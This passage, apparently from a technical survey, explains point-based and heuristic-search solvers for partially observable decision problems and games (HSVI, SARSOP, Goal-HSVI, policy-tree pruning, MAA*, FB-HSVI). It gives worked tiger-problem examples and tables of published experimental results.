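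HSVI has made no backups yet, so the trial repeats these three steps until the tolerance reaches the initial gap of 220. This happens when $0.95^{-t}\ge220$, or $t\ge105.2$, so the trial stops after 106 steps. The first four backups on the way out give these bounds:

| Depth | Belief | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 0.5 | −20 | 189 |
| 104 | 0.97 | −12.3 | 188.4 |
| 103 | 0.85 | −14.6 | 178.1 |
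| 102 | 0.5 | −17.4 | 176.8 |

The lower bound rises at depth 104 because the backup finds the plan of opening the right door and then listening forever, which is worth $6.7-0.95\cdot20=-12.3$. The next two backups pass this gain to the beliefs that lead there. After the trial, the gap at 0.85 is smaller than the gap at 0.15, so the second trial starts with a growl from the right.

A first trial of 106 steps that visits only three different beliefs is wasteful. For their experiments, Smith and Simmons used an "anytime" variant, in which the target for each trial is only to reduce the gap at the starting belief to 95% of its current size. In the tiger problem the first target is 209 and the tolerance after one step is $209/0.95=220$, so the trial ends there. Trials get longer once the gap at the starting belief is smaller than the gaps further along.

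### Why HSVI terminates

The proof counts histories. Call a history finished if the gap at its belief is within the tolerance for its depth. Backups never widen a gap, so a finished history stays finished. If $G$ is the largest gap at the outset, every history of length

$$T=\left\lceil\frac{\ln(G/\varepsilon)}{\ln(1/\gamma)}\right\rceil$$

is finished before the search begins, which means that no trial can be longer than $T$ steps.

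A trial ends at a finished history, whose excess gap is zero or negative. HSVI reached it by picking the observation with the largest weighted excess gap, so no other observation that could have followed the same action has a positive excess gap. By the inequality above, the next backup finishes the history one step earlier. That history was unfinished until then, because otherwise the trial would have stopped there. So every trial finishes at least one new history.

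A history has at most $|A||O|$ one-step continuations, where $|A|$ and $|O|$ are the numbers of actions and observations. There are therefore only finitely many histories of length up to $T$, and the empty history at the start must eventually be finished. Each trial makes at most $T$ backups, so HSVI terminates after at most

$$T\cdot\frac{(|A||O|)^{T+1}-1}{|A||O|-1}$$

of them. The resulting policy, which follows the best α-vector, is within ε of optimal. If the user interrupts the run, the loss is at most the current gap at the starting belief.

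For the tiger problem, with three actions, two observations and $T=106$, the limit is about $4\times10^{84}$ backups, but modern solvers of this type finish in less than a second. The proof treats every history separately, whereas many histories in the tiger problem share the same belief, and a backup at one belief also tightens the bounds at others.

The counting argument fails with infinitely many actions or observations, because every trial could finish a new history and still leave infinitely many unfinished, perhaps always including the starting belief. The same problem arises in games, where a player can randomise in infinitely many ways, so HSVI for one-sided games needs a different stopping rule.

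### The first experiments and HSVI2

In 2004, Smith and Simmons compared HSVI with published results for the first version of PBVI. For each problem, they took the best average reward that both algorithms reached and measured how long each took to reach it.

| Problem | States | Reward to reach | PBVI | HSVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger-Grid | 36 | 2.25 | 3,448 s | 1,053 s |
| Hallway | 61 | 0.52 | 100–200 s | 163 s |
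| Hallway2 | 93 | 0.34 | 360 s | 181 s |
| Tag | 870 | −9.18 | 180,880 s | 39 s |
| RockSample[4,4] | 257 | 17.1 | about 2,000 s | 23 s |

HSVI had little or no advantage on the small mazes, where the time spent solving linear programs offset much of the benefit of its better search. The 4,600-fold speedup on Tag is partly due to the weakness of the first version of PBVI, which caught the opponent in only 59% of runs. A later version of PBVI with a better rule for adding beliefs scored −6.75, much closer to HSVI's −6.37.

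Smith and Simmons also designed RockSample for these tests. A rover on an $n\times n$ map knows where $k$ rocks are but not which are valuable. The reward is 10 for sampling a valuable rock and −10 for sampling a worthless one. The rover can check rocks from a distance, but less reliably the farther away they are. Their largest instance, with a 7 × 7 map and eight rocks, had 12,545 states, about ten times as many as most problems solvers handled at the time. HSVI scored 15.1 on it after almost three hours. HSVI2 passed that score in about six seconds, a speedup of more than 300 times after correcting for a faster computer.

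Besides the sawtooth rule, HSVI2 gained speed from better handling of zeros. Most beliefs give zero probability to most states, so a backup computes the new α-vector's entries only for states with nonzero probability. It marks the other entries as missing, and HSVI2 skips the vector at any belief that gives nonzero probability to a state whose entry is missing. This masking made lower-bound updates about five times faster, and faster routines for sparse vectors gave a further speedup of about 50 times.

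HSVI2 also starts from a tighter upper bound, the fast informed bound, which assumes that the player learns the hidden state one step late. In the tiger problem this lowers the corner values from 200 to 92.8 and the longest possible trial from 106 steps to 93. Assuming a delay of two steps tightens the bound further. At the start of the tiger problem, Krale and colleagues obtained a bound of 49.6 with the longer delay, compared with 87.2 for the fast informed bound. On a maintenance problem with two machine components, the two-step delay cut the running time of SARSOP, a successor of HSVI2, from 616 seconds to 106.

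For many problems, the upper bound remains loose. On Hallway2, Smith and Simmons found that HSVI2 quickly reached a policy that seemed close to optimal, while its bounds stayed far apart. Two decades later, in tests by Krale and colleagues, the gap on Hallway2 after an hour of SARSOP was still 1.56 times the lower bound, or 1.35 times with the two-step delay. The policy was guaranteed to achieve the lower bound, but a user could not rule out another policy worth more than twice as much.

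### SARSOP

PBVI and HSVI back up beliefs that the player can reach from the start by some sequence of actions. SARSOP (Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee, 2008), which stands for "successive approximations of the reachable space under optimal policies", concentrates on beliefs that the player can reach by acting optimally. In the tiger problem, these are 0.03, 0.15, 0.5, 0.85 and 0.97. An optimal player opens a door before the belief can reach 0.995.

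The solver is looking for the optimal policy, so it cannot know in advance which beliefs that policy reaches. Kurniawati and colleagues conclude that this is the source of the difficulty, based on theorems from *What Makes Some POMDP Problems Easy to Approximate?* by Hsu, Lee and Rong (2007). Given a small set of beliefs with a member near every belief reachable under an optimal policy, an algorithm can approximate the value in time polynomial in the size of the set. If the algorithm is not given such a set, the approximation is NP-hard, even when a small one exists.

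SARSOP therefore estimates the set and refines the estimate as the bounds improve. It picks actions and observations along each path as HSVI2 does, but changes the following parts of the search.

To decide when to end a path, SARSOP calculates how low the upper bound at each belief must be for the gap at the initial belief to reach its target, given the current bounds elsewhere in the tree. It can stop at a belief that meets this requirement, even if the gap there is still wide. It continues past the usual stopping point if it predicts that a deeper belief will raise the lower bound at the initial belief. It predicts a belief's value by averaging the values of earlier beliefs with similar initial upper bounds and similar uncertainty.

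If one action's upper bound at a belief is below another's lower bound, the first action is not optimal there, and SARSOP deletes all the beliefs it sampled after that action. Suppose the lower and upper bounds at the start of the tiger problem are 15 and 40. Opening a door there is worth at most $-45+0.95\cdot40=-7$, which is less than 15, so SARSOP deletes the beliefs that follow from opening a door.

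SARSOP deletes an α-vector if other vectors are better at all the remaining sampled beliefs and in a small neighbourhood around each. It checks the neighbourhoods because a computed policy is never exactly optimal and may lead the player to beliefs slightly different from the sampled ones.

On six simulated robot tasks, Kurniawati and colleagues ran SARSOP and the public version of HSVI2 on the same computer.

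| Task | States | SARSOP | HSVI2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater navigation | 2,653 | 722.6 in 72 s | 721.5 in 720 s |
| Grasping | 1,253 | 320.0 in 8 s | 319.9 in 60 s |
| Exploration with an uncertain map | 15,517 | 1.58 million in 5,400 s | 1.43 million in 7,200 s |
| RockSample[7,8] | 12,545 | 21.27 in 400 s | 21.27 in 250 s |
| Tag | 870 | −6.13 in 6 s | −6.40 in 7,200 s |
| Home care | 5,408 | 16.86 in 960 s | 16.88 in 2,880 s |

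HSVI2 won only on RockSample, where masking gave it the advantage. The rover always knows its own position, so its beliefs assign zero probability to most states. With masking switched off, HSVI2 reached only 18.98 after 400 seconds.

Because SARSOP focuses on optimal play, its policy may choose badly when something else drives the player to beliefs that optimal play would not reach. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), which uses SARSOP for near-optimal baselines, notes this problem and addresses it by looking one step ahead during play and comparing the actions by the values of the beliefs that follow.

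SARSOP also accepts only one discount factor for the whole problem. *Integrating Low-Thrust Transfer Dynamics into POMDP Planning for On-Orbit Servicing* (2026) plans for a spacecraft whose manoeuvres take different lengths of time, so longer ones should discount the future more. It represents the extra discount as a probability that the mission ends during the manoeuvre, so the solver needs no changes.

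### Problems without a discount factor

Some tasks have no natural discount. For example, when a robot must reach a goal using as little energy as possible, each unit of energy counts equally no matter when it is used. A Goal-POMDP models such tasks by giving every step a positive cost until the player reaches a goal state, and the player minimizes the expected total cost. Any policy now gives an upper bound on the cost, and the lower bound is the optimistic one, so HSVI follows the action with the lowest lower bound.

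Horák, Bošanský and Chatterjee (2018) show in *Goal-HSVI* that HSVI2 can fail here in several ways. The initial policies, which repeat one action forever, may never reach the goal and so have infinite cost. More seriously, with $\gamma=1$ the tolerance $\varepsilon\gamma^{-t}$ is ε at every depth, so it never grows to exceed the gap between the bounds.

They construct a problem in which a trial runs forever. The player starts in a state $r$, where it can leave by either of two exits at a cost of 50 or wait at a cost of 1 per step. Each wait in $r$ has a 0.2 probability of moving the player to one of two other states, which are equally likely. In one of these states the first exit costs 1 and the second costs 99, and in the other state the costs are swapped. The player never learns which state it is in, so either exit costs 50 on average however long it has waited, and it should leave immediately.

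The initial lower bound at $r$ is only 6, because the fast informed bound assumes that the player will soon learn its state. Waiting therefore has a much lower estimated cost than leaving. During the trial, the estimated total cost of waiting falls from 6 to 5.2 to 4.7 and levels off near 3.8. It never reaches 50, so the trial never includes an exit. With discounting, the growing tolerance would have ended the trial.

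Goal-HSVI starts from the policy that picks every action with equal probability. Since the goal is reachable from every state, this policy always gets there eventually and has a finite cost. Let $C$ be its highest expected cost from any state and $c_{\min}$ the lowest cost of a step. Goal-HSVI ends a trial when the gap is at most $\eta\varepsilon$, for some fixed $\eta<1$, or when the trial reaches

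$$T=\frac{C}{c_{\min}}\cdot\frac{C-\eta\varepsilon}{(1-\eta)\varepsilon}$$

steps. The limit works because long paths are expensive. A path of $T$ steps costs at least $c_{\min}T$. If the policy that the search follows reached the limit with a probability above $p=(1-\eta)\varepsilon/(C-\eta\varepsilon)$, those paths alone would push its cost above $C$, which is impossible for a cost computed from lower bounds. So at most a share $p$ of the probability ends at the limit, where the gap is at most $C$, and the rest ends with a gap of at most $\eta\varepsilon$. The gap at the start is then at most $pC+(1-p)\eta\varepsilon=\varepsilon$.

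A depth limit alone is not enough, because if a trial ends without changing either bound, the next trial will take the same path. Goal-HSVI therefore keeps a list of the histories it has fully explored and avoids them.

In the waiting problem, where $C$ is 50.5, the limit means a trial could last 6,174 steps with the settings from the experiments, $\varepsilon=2$ and $\eta=0.8$. The practical version starts with a limit of one step and raises it when it has explored every history within the limit or when a trial makes too little progress.

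Horák and colleagues ran Goal-HSVI with a 15-minute limit per problem and compared it with RTDP-Bel, the table-based solver without guarantees. In the larger Hallway maze, Goal-HSVI's policy had an average cost of 29.2 and always reached the goal. RTDP-Bel's policy had an average cost of 356.1 and failed to reach the goal within 2,000 steps in 16.5% of plays. On three RockSample problems, the two solvers found policies of similar quality, but RTDP-Bel took less time. Goal-HSVI closed the gap between its lower and upper bounds to within ε on only two of the eight problems. In the larger Hallway maze, the bounds were still 13.4 and 66.4.

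The argument for the depth limit requires every step to have a positive cost, so it does not apply to a player who only wants to maximize the probability of ever reaching a target. Ho, Feather and colleagues (2024) show in *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* that adding a discount to such a problem can give misleading bounds. On the Refuel8 benchmark, SARSOP with $\gamma=0.95$ returned lower and upper bounds that were both 0.184. These were correct for the discounted problem, but the best achievable probability of reaching the target is about 0.445.

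Without a discount, upper bounds can get stuck. If two beliefs lead to each other and both have an upper bound of 1, a backup at either one gives the move to the other a value of 1, so neither bound ever falls. Ho and colleagues' algorithm, HSVI-RP, periodically resets the upper bounds of the beliefs it has expanded to their lower bounds. It keeps the upper bounds at the edge of the explored region, and repeated backups then raise the reset bounds to the smallest values consistent with that edge. On Refuel8 it obtained bounds of 0.445 and 0.446 in 20 seconds. Its lower bound converges to the optimal probability if some optimal policy needs only finite memory, but its upper bound may never converge. On the larger Refuel20, the bounds were 0.328 and 0.999.

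## Dynamic programming over policy trees

One-player solvers plan over a belief about the hidden state, which the player can compute from its own history. With several players, the best action also depends on what the others will do, so a belief over hidden states is not enough. *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues, 2004) adds the other players' remaining plans to the belief. It introduced the first exact dynamic programming algorithm for POSGs, which works for any number of players and any rewards.

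### Policy trees

A deterministic plan for a finite horizon is a tree. The root holds the first action, and one branch for each possible observation leads to the next action. With two observations, a tree for horizon $t$ has $2^t-1$ places for an action. With two actions to choose from at each place, a player has

$$2^{2^t-1}$$

different trees. That makes 2 trees at horizon 1, then 8, 128 and 32,768 at horizon 4, and about 2.1 billion at horizon 5.

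In principle, one could solve a POSG by listing every player's policy trees in a table, computing the expected rewards for each combination, and solving the table as a one-shot game. With two players who each have two actions and two observations, the table has about 1.07 billion entries at horizon 4. Bernstein and colleagues wanted to delete the useless trees without writing out this table.

### Building the trees from the last step

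The algorithm starts with the trees for the last step, which are single actions, and adds one step at the front in each round. Every tree has a vector, as in a POMDP, but the vector is longer. It has one number for each combination of a hidden state and a tree for each of the other players. For two players with trees $q_1$ and $q_2$, whose first actions are $a_1$ and $a_2$, player $i$'s number is

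$$V_i(s,q_1,q_2)=r_i(s,a_1,a_2)+\sum_{s',z_1,z_2}P(s',z_1,z_2\mid s,a_1,a_2)\,V_i(s',q_1^{z_1},q_2^{z_2}),$$

where $q_1^{z_1}$ is the part of player 1's tree that remains after observation $z_1$. A round has three steps.

1. **Extend.** For each player, the algorithm combines the trees kept from the previous round into longer ones, just as exact value iteration does for one player, so $n$ trees become $|A|\cdot n^{|O|}$.
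2. **Evaluate.** It computes the new vectors from the old ones with the formula above.
3. **Prune.** It deletes any tree that the player can do without, whatever the hidden state and whatever trees the others follow. It goes back and forth between the players until it finds nothing more to delete.

Pruning has to alternate between players because deleting one player's policy tree shortens the other players' value vectors. If player 1 kept a tree only because it was good against one of player 2's trees, player 1 can delete it once player 2's tree is gone.

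This kind of belief avoids nested beliefs. Player 1 doesn't need to know what player 2 believes, because player 2's remaining tree determines what player 2 will do. But the algorithm works backwards and can't tell which beliefs will arise, so it must keep every tree that is uniquely best at some belief, even if that belief never arises.

### The pruning test

Let $v_j$ be the vector of the tree under test and $v_k$ the vectors of the same player's other trees. The algorithm looks for the belief $b$, over states and the others' trees, at which the tree has the largest lead:

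$$\begin{aligned}\text{maximize}\quad&\delta\\ \text{subject to}\quad&\sum_{s,q}b(s,q)\,\big[v_j(s,q)-v_k(s,q)\big]\ge\delta\quad\text{for every }k\ne j,\\&\sum_{s,q}b(s,q)=1,\qquad b(s,q)\ge 0.\end{aligned}$$

This is a linear program. If the maximum $\delta$ is zero or less, then at every belief some other tree is at least as good as the tree being tested, and the algorithm deletes the tested tree.

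Each linear program has a second form, its dual, which here amounts to a search for probabilities $p(k)$ on the other trees such that

$$\sum_{k\ne j}p(k)\,v_k(s,q)\ge v_j(s,q)\quad\text{for every }s\text{ and }q.$$

The algorithm can delete a tree exactly when some random choice among the others does at least as well in every case. Game theorists call this very weak dominance because a tie in every case is enough.

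Suppose player 2 in hidden matching pennies can also pass in the last step, which gives player 1 a payoff of 0.3 whatever the coin shows. If the coin shows heads, player 2 loses 2 by picking heads, and if it shows tails, player 2 loses 1 by picking tails. Passing is better in each case, so neither heads nor tails alone dominates it. But picking heads with probability 2/5 and tails with probability 3/5 gives player 2 an expected loss of only 0.2 whatever the coin shows, so the algorithm deletes passing. If player 2 lost only 0.1 by passing, then passing would be the best choice whenever the probability that the coin shows heads is between about 0.37 and 0.45, and the algorithm would keep it.

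Pruning a short policy tree also eliminates every longer tree that contains it. In one of the experiments below, the algorithm pruned two of the eight two-step trees, so it did not have to build any of the 22,400 four-step trees (out of 32,768) that contain at least one of them.

Bernstein and colleagues prove that these deletions are valid in the full game. If a full plan contains a deleted tree, replacing that tree with a random draw from the mixture of trees that dominates it gives a plan that does at least as well, whatever state play has reached and whatever the other players do. The new plan randomizes during play, but a player who remembers its whole history can get the same effect by picking one complete tree at random before the start. A mixture of other complete trees therefore dominates the original plan. The algorithm gives the same result as writing out the full table and repeatedly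 deleting very weakly dominated rows and columns.

### What elimination preserves

An equilibrium among the surviving trees is also an equilibrium of the full game, because if a player could gain by switching to a deleted tree, it could gain at least as much by switching to the surviving trees that dominate it. Deletion can still remove some of the full game's equilibria, and how much this matters depends on the rewards.

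In a cooperative game, the algorithm returns an optimal joint policy. If an optimal policy uses a deleted tree, the team can replace that tree with the mixture that dominates it without lowering the policy's value, so at least one tree in the mixture must do just as well. At the final horizon, the algorithm evaluates all combinations of surviving trees at the starting distribution and picks the best.

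In a zero-sum game, all equilibria have the same value, so it doesn't matter that pruning removes some of them. A linear program over the table of surviving trees gives each player an optimal random choice. In hidden matching pennies without the option to pass, player 1's action in the last step has no effect, so its two one-step trees have identical vectors and the algorithm deletes one. The game at the start then reduces to player 1's choice of coin against player 2's guess, which is the original table with its value of 0.2.

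Using policy trees is wasteful for two-player zero-sum games. Koller and Megiddo's linear program grows with the number of joint histories, which is 65,536 for a four-step game with two actions and two observations per player, while a table of all tree pairs has over a billion entries. However, Bernstein and colleagues' method also covers general-sum games and games with more than two players.

In a general-sum game, dynamic programming produces a reduced set of policy trees for each player, and someone still has to choose an equilibrium from these sets. The reduction may have removed the best equilibria.

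| | Player 2 trusts | Player 2 guards |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 trusts | 3, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 guards | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both players trusting is an equilibrium, since a player who switches to guarding still gets 3. But guarding is never worse than trusting and sometimes better, so the algorithm deletes trust for both players and leaves only the equilibrium worth 1 each. Ties also cause a problem when player 1 is indifferent between two actions, one of which would give player 2 a large reward. The algorithm deletes one of the two arbitrarily, so player 2's payoff can depend on the order of the tests.

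Bernstein and colleagues explain that even a stricter test, which deletes a tree only if a mixture beats it in every case, deletes too much. Suppose a shop threatens a price war if a rival opens next door. A price war loses the shop money in every state, so the algorithm would delete that branch early on. The complete plan isn't strictly dominated, though, because the shop never has to carry out the threat if the rival believes it and stays away. Many game theorists would be glad to lose an equilibrium that rests on such a threat, but it is an equilibrium of the full game. In 2004, Bernstein and colleagues left open whether some version of the algorithm could prune only weakly or only strictly dominated strategies.

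### The broadcast channel experiment

Bernstein and colleagues tested the algorithm on one small cooperative problem. Two transmitters share a channel, and each has room for one waiting message. At each step, each transmitter decides whether to send. The team gets a reward of 1 if exactly one message goes out, and nothing if the two collide. Each transmitter then gets a noisy signal of whether a message got through. After a successful transmission, the first transmitter's buffer refills with probability 0.9 per step and the second's with 0.1.

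On a computer with 2 gigabytes of memory, building all policy trees without pruning worked up to horizon 3. Dynamic programming reached horizon 4, with about 1% of the trees left after pruning. *Dynamic Programming Approximations for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Kumar and Zilberstein, 2009) gives the exact numbers of remaining trees, which can be used to calculate how many trees the algorithm had to build in each round.

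| Horizon | All trees per player | Trees built | Trees kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 128 | 72 | 20 |
| 4 | 32,768 | 800 | 300 |

One more round would have turned the 300 trees into 180,000 per player, or 32.4 billion pairs. Storing an eight-byte value for each pair in each of the problem's five states would take about 1.3 terabytes. The tests also get slower. Hansen and Bowman, in *Improved Vector Pruning in Exact Algorithms for Solving POMDPs*, point out that the size of these linear programs severely limits exact solvers even for one player. The vectors are longer in a game because they also cover the other players' trees. At horizon 4, the first test already has about 4,000 variables.

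The best pair of trees at horizon 4 earns 3.89 if both buffers start full. A fixed schedule, in which the first transmitter sends in steps 1, 3 and 4 and the second sends in step 2, earns the same without either transmitter using its signal. The expected rewards are 1, 1, 0.99 and 0.9, because the first transmitter's buffer has two chances to refill before its second turn and one before its third. The experiment therefore shows that pruning works, but on a problem where the players had little to gain from reacting to what they observe.

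Bernstein, Amato and colleagues (2008), in *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, later extended the approach to cooperative games with an infinite horizon. Because the policy trees would be infinite, they used finite-state controllers instead, which choose actions and change their internal state with each observation. Their method converges to the optimal value in the limit.

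### Pruning with a bounded error

Pruning cannot make exact solution tractable in general, because finite-horizon team problems are NEXP-complete. Zilberstein (2012) notes that even ε-approximation is hard and that optimal algorithms for teams therefore have mostly theoretical significance.

Kumar and Zilberstein keep the backward construction but also delete trees that are only slightly useful. Their first method, EPrune, starts with the trees that are best at the corners of the belief space, where the player is certain of the state and of the other players' trees. It then tests the remaining trees one at a time with the same linear program as before, except that a tree must beat all the kept trees by at least ε at some belief. If it doesn't, EPrune discards it. If it does, EPrune adds whichever remaining tree is best at that belief.

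The result of pruning depends on the order in which trees are considered. Kumar and Zilberstein give an example with three vectors where one order keeps all three and another keeps only one, which is within ε of the others everywhere. Their second method, IEPrune, therefore revisits the kept trees, tentatively removes groups of them, and restores any that are needed. It keeps fewer trees for the same ε.

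Each pass of either method lowers the value by at most $\varepsilon$ at any belief, and these losses add up over passes. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and one pass per player per step, a two-player team could lose up to 2 over 100 steps. The same reasoning applies to games with opposed or mixed rewards, where at an equilibrium among the remaining trees, no player can gain more than the accumulated error by switching to a deleted tree. Either method may return an inexact solution, and in a cooperative game it may delete every optimal joint policy.

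In practice, users limit the number of trees, and that limit determines the error ε. For the broadcast channel, Kumar and Zilberstein allowed each player at most 30 trees and raised ε until the trees fitted. This kept the work per step constant, so they could plan for 100 steps.

| Horizon | EPrune | IEPrune | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 1.99 |
| 10 | 9.29 | 9.29 | 4.90 |
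| 100 | 73.10 | 82.10 | 48.39 |

A simple fixed schedule, in which the first transmitter keeps sending after the second step, gives the team an expected reward of 9.29 over 10 steps, the same as both methods. Over 100 steps it gives 90.29, while IEPrune fell short of that by at least 8 and EPrune by at least 17.

Kumar and Zilberstein also added IEPrune to memory-bounded dynamic programming, an existing heuristic for teams that keeps only a few trees that are best at sampled beliefs. On a 100-state task in which two robots push boxes, the combined solver stored 2,500 pairs of trees instead of 11,664. At horizon 50 it scored 268, against 278 for the version that stored all the pairs, and took 390 seconds per step instead of 470. The error bound here is relative to the heuristic, which has no guarantee of its own. All of these tests used cooperative tasks, so they don't show how well the method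 does when players have opposed interests.

### One step at a time, from the front

*Approximate Solutions for Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Common Payoffs* (Emery-Montemerlo, Gordon and colleagues, 2004) presents a method for robot teams that replaces the full problem with a series of one-step Bayesian games instead of planning backwards. In each game, every player acts once and has some private information, here its own history.

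At each time step, the method lists the histories that each robot could have, with the probability of every combination. It scores each joint action by its immediate reward plus an estimate of the team's future reward. It then looks for decision rules that give the highest expected score. The robots act on these rules, and the next game begins. All the robots can do the same calculation, so each knows how the others will respond to whatever they have seen.

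The saving comes from choosing only one action per history. With two actions and two observations, a player at step 4 of a deterministic plan has eight observation histories. This gives 256 decision rules, compared with 32,768 four-step policy trees. The method also starts from the initial distribution, so it never evaluates situations that the team's earlier choices have ruled out.

The method estimates later rewards with a heuristic such as QMDP, which assumes that uncertainty is about to disappear. For a team of robots, this means assuming that they will never fail to coordinate after that. The method may therefore undervalue actions that gather information or make it easier for the robots to predict each other later.

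Even with a perfect estimate, the method of Emery-Montemerlo and colleagues guarantees only decision rules that are locally optimal with respect to that estimate, so its search can stop at a pair that neither player can improve alone. This can happen to the two rescuers from the opening section when the penalty for splitting up is 20. If both follow their own signals, either rescuer does much worse by being the only one to start ignoring theirs, but the pair would do better if both always went to the same agreed door. Unlike ε-pruning, the method has no bound on how far its result is from the best joint policy.

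This approach scales much further. Emery-Montemerlo's doctoral thesis, *Game-Theoretic Control for Robot Teams* (2005), reduced the computation again by grouping similar histories, and let the robots communicate when the expected benefit justified the bandwidth. The resulting controllers ran in real time in a series of tag games, first in simulation and then on physical robots.

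## Heuristic search for cooperative teams

The players in a Dec-POMDP can agree on a plan beforehand, so one central planner can make it for them. The planner chooses a decision rule for each player at each step, and the players apply these rules to their own histories during play. The team problem then has a single decision-maker, who sees nothing during play and whose actions are decision rules for the whole team. Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues showed how to run HSVI for this planner in *Optimally Solving Dec-POMDPs as Continuous-State MDPs*, a 2013 conference paper that they expanded into a journal article in 2016.

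### Searching a tree of decision rules

In 2005, Szer, Charpillet and Zilberstein published an earlier method, multi-agent A* (MAA*), that also searches forward over decision rules. A* is a standard search algorithm that always extends the most promising partial plan. In MAA*, a partial plan is a list of the team's decision rules for the first few steps. Its score is the expected reward from those steps plus an overestimate of what the remaining steps can add, such as the reward the players could collect if they saw the hidden state. The search stops when a complete plan scores at least as high as every remaining partial plan.

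For example, in the two-player tiger problem, each player can listen or open a door, and the rewards depend on both choices.

| | Other player listens | Other player opens the good door | Other player opens the tiger's door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listens | −2 | 9 | −101 |
| Opens the good door | 9 | 20 | −100 |
| Opens the tiger's door | −101 | −100 | −50 |

If both players listen, each hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time, independently of the other. Opening a door resets the problem.

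With a horizon of 2 and no discounting, players who knew where the tiger was could earn 20 in the second step. A plan in which both players listen first therefore scores −2 + 20 = 18, and MAA* extends it first. In the second step each player has heard one of two growls and has three actions, which gives nine rules per player and 81 joint rules. The best is to listen again, for a total of −4. The two plans in which both players first open the same door each score −15 + 20 = 5, so MAA* has to extend them too, but it finds nothing better than −17. All other first steps score −26 or less, so the search ends after examining 243 of the 729 joint policies.

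This saving helps MAA* only over a few steps, because the number of joint rules grows doubly exponentially with each step. If two players each have two actions and two observations, there are 4 joint rules in the first step and 65,536 in the fourth. MAA* also repeats work. The team ends up in the same situation whether both players open the left door or both open the right door, but MAA* plans the remaining steps separately for each case.

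### The occupancy state

Dibangoye and colleagues replace the list of past rules with the occupancy state $\xi$, the joint distribution over hidden states and all players' histories. If the players use rules $d_1$ and $d_2$, the next occupancy state is

$$\xi'(s',(\theta_1,z_1),(\theta_2,z_2))=\sum_s \xi(s,\theta_1,\theta_2)\,P(s',z_1,z_2\mid s,d_1(\theta_1),d_2(\theta_2)),$$

where $\theta_i$ is player $i$'s history and $z_i$ its new observation. A team always has a best joint policy that doesn't randomise. A player's observations then determine its actions, so it is enough to record the observations.

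In the tiger problem, $\xi$ initially assigns probability 0.5 to the tiger being on each side, and both players' histories are empty. If both players listen, the probability that the tiger is on the left and both hear it there is $0.5\cdot0.85\cdot0.85\approx0.361$. The other entries are computed the same way.

| Player 1 heard | Player 2 heard | Tiger on the left | Tiger on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
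| left | left | 0.361 | 0.011 |
| left | right | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| right | left | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| right | right | 0.011 | 0.361 |

The planner can now evaluate any rule for the next step. If each player opens the door away from its growl, both choose correctly with probability 0.7225, they choose different doors with probability 0.255, and both open the tiger's door with probability 0.0225. The expected reward is $14.45-25.5-1.125\approx-12.2$, so listening again, at −2, is better. Players who could compare growls would open a door only when the growls agreed and would earn 12.8 on average. The planner cannot use that rule, because player 1 cannot tell the first row from the second and must act the same way in both.

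The occupancy state and the next rules determine the expected reward and the next occupancy state, so the planner doesn't need to track how the team reached the current one. *Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search* (2012) had already used this approach for an easier class of teams, in which no player's actions affect another player's state or observations. In that class, a distribution over states is enough, without histories, and the complexity falls from NEXP to NP.

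### Why the value is convex

A fixed joint policy for the remaining steps has a vector, as a one-player plan does, but with one number for each combination of a hidden state and a pair of histories. The policy's value is the average of these numbers weighted by the occupancy state, just as a one-player plan's value is an average weighted by the belief. In the last step of the tiger problem, the vector for listening is −2 in every entry. If each player instead opens the door away from the growl they heard, the entries are 20 where both heard correctly, −50 where both heard wrongly and −100 where they disagree. If the growls were 95% accurate, the occupancy state would put more weight on the 20s, and opening a door would have a value of 8.4.

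The planner can pick whichever policy is best at the current occupancy state, so the value function is convex for the same reason as with one player. But the occupancy state grows as play continues. In the tiger problem, it has 524,288 entries after nine rounds of listening, whereas a belief always has two.

### Running HSVI on occupancy states

Because the value function is convex, Dibangoye and colleagues could keep both of HSVI's bounds. Vectors give the lower bound, and stored points with the sawtooth rule give the upper bound. The upper bound starts from the value of the problem in which the players see the state. Their algorithm, feature-based HSVI (FB-HSVI), runs trials as HSVI does, following the joint rule with the highest upper bound. Each joint rule leads to only one next occupancy state, so the algorithm doesn't have to choose an observation. A trial ends when the gap between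 the bounds is at most ε divided by the horizon.

The algorithm stops after finitely many trials. There are finitely many deterministic rules, so the team can reach only finitely many occupancy states, and each trial closes the gap at one or more of them. The algorithm returns a joint policy within ε of optimal, and each player needs only their own rules to carry it out.

Each backup still has to find the best joint rule. For a fixed vector of later values, the value of a joint rule splits into one term for each pair of histories:

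$$\max_{d_1,d_2}\ \sum_{\theta_1,\theta_2} w\big(\theta_1,\theta_2,d_1(\theta_1),d_2(\theta_2)\big),$$

where $w(\theta_1,\theta_2,a_1,a_2)$ is the expected reward plus later value if the players take actions $a_1$ and $a_2$, weighted by the probability of that pair of histories. This is a constraint optimisation problem. It has one variable for each history of each player, whose value is the action to take, and one table of payoffs for each pair of histories.

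In the last step of the tiger problem, there are four variables and four tables. When both players have heard the tiger on the left, both opening the right door contributes 6.7. When they have heard different sides, each opening the door opposite the growl it heard contributes −12.75. Player 1's action after a left growl appears in both tables, so the solver must choose one action that accounts for both. It sets the variables one at a time and abandons a partial assignment once the remaining tables cannot raise its total to that of the best rule found so far. Dibangoye and colleagues used an existing constraint solver for this. Later implementations write the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers.

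### Merging histories

Suppose both tiger players listen twice. A player who heard left and then right has the same belief about the tiger, and about what its teammate has heard, as one who heard right and then left. The same plan is best in both cases, so the planner can treat the two histories as one. In general, FB-HSVI merges two histories of a player if they give the same probabilities for the hidden state and the other players' histories. Merging them does not lower the value of the best joint plan. After ten rounds of listening, it reduces each player's 1,024 histories to 11, and the number of pairs from over a million to 121. That still leaves $3^{22}$, or about 31 billion, joint rules for the next step, which is why the constraint solver matters.

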